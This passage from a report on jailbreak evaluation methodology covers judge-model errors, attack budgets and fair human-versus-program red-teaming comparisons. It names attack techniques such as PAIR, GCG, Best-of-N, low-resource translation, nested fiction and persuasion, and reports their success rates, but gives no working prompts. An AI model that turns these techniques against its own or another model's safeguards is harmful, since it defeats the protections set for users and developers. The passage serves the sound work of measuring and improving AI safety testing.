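Judges can do much worse than this on answers to adversarial prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with human labels on 6,642 answers from five attacks on four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. However, the researchers had kept only answers that another judge had marked as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on a typical set of answers would be higher.

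Correcting for these errors can change which attack looks best. In one case, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR but the lowest corrected ASR. Hughes and colleagues checked their Best-of-N successes by hand, so this does not undermine their results.

Human review is the most direct remedy. In the example with six attacks, a reviewer would have to read about 60 answers to remove all the false successes, a modest task for a test of 240 behaviours. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found judge bias of up to 25% for some attacks, and they recommend checking about 100 examples by hand in larger tests.

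Testers can also require several apparent successes on a behaviour before counting it as broken. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this more reliable than stopping at the first one. Adding more judges helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some behaviours, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong.

A stricter judge reduces false successes but may miss real ones. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of harmful answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Reviewers should therefore also read a sample of the attacks the judge marked as failures.

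Using the same judge for people and programs does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. The same could happen with people and programs if their attacks produce different styles of answer.

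### Whether published success rates can be compared

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. They judged the answers in three ways, using a trained classifier as well as the refusal-phrase check and language-model judge described earlier. The table shows average ASRs for five of the attacks.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model |
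|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation had the highest attack success rate of all eight attacks under the first two methods and the lowest under the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers had merely translated the request back into English. The classifier scored translation much higher than the language model did and persuasion much lower, so no single correction could convert one method's scores into another's.

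The budget could also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, rewriting had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while nested fictional scenes had 32% with one. When each attack could produce at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenes rose to 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not fully explain the reversal.

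These experiments were small, and the team did not repeat them to measure chance variation. The language model that judged the answers had also helped to write or select prompts for some attacks, including persuasion, which may have favoured those attacks. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but they are good evidence that attack success rates from different papers should not be ranked together unless the judging and budgets match.

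Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison on Llama 2 13B. One attack varied the model's randomness settings and chose the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG had one answer per request. Their ASRs were 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another. In their own test on a smaller Llama 2 model, repeating plain requests 50 times reached an ASR of 83%. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

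Small technical choices can change the success rate of the same attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings and got attack success rates from 71% to 85%, or 47% without a system message. A program can therefore do worse than human red teamers because of its configuration.

### What a fair test would fix in advance

A fair comparison needs its rules before anyone sees the results. At a minimum, they should cover six points:

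1. Both sides attack the same version of the target, with the same system prompt, filters and randomness settings.
2. Both sides have the same access. If a program can see a detector's confidence score or the target's token probabilities, people can see them too.
3. Both sides can send the same number of messages per conversation, unlike in the 2024 comparison.
4. The rules state limits on queries, working hours, computation and restarts, and say when an attacker must stop.
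5. Reviewers do not know whether a person or a program made the attack. They see the original request and the answer, without the attack prompt, which would often give its source away.
6. The results include each person's score and the group's combined coverage, as well as the score of each program run and the combined coverage of all the runs.

Giving people and programs the same access makes their skill easier to compare, but that access may not match what real attackers have. A developer who wants to estimate the risk from ordinary users should give both sides only what those users would have. The test should also repeat plain requests as often as the attacks, as a baseline for both sides.

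A fair comparison describes the human participants in as much detail as the program. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, testers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Testers should also justify summarising human performance differently from the model's. A red teaming study that followed this rule would have to justify comparing a crowd's combined coverage with a single program run.

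The test must also be large enough. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 58%. When both sides attack the same scenarios, the ones that only one side broke are more informative. Suppose that in the invented test, people and the program both broke the same ten scenarios, people alone broke five others, and the program alone broke two others. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as five to two about 45% of the time, so the people's lead would be weak evidence that they were better. The test would still show that each side found weaknesses the other missed.
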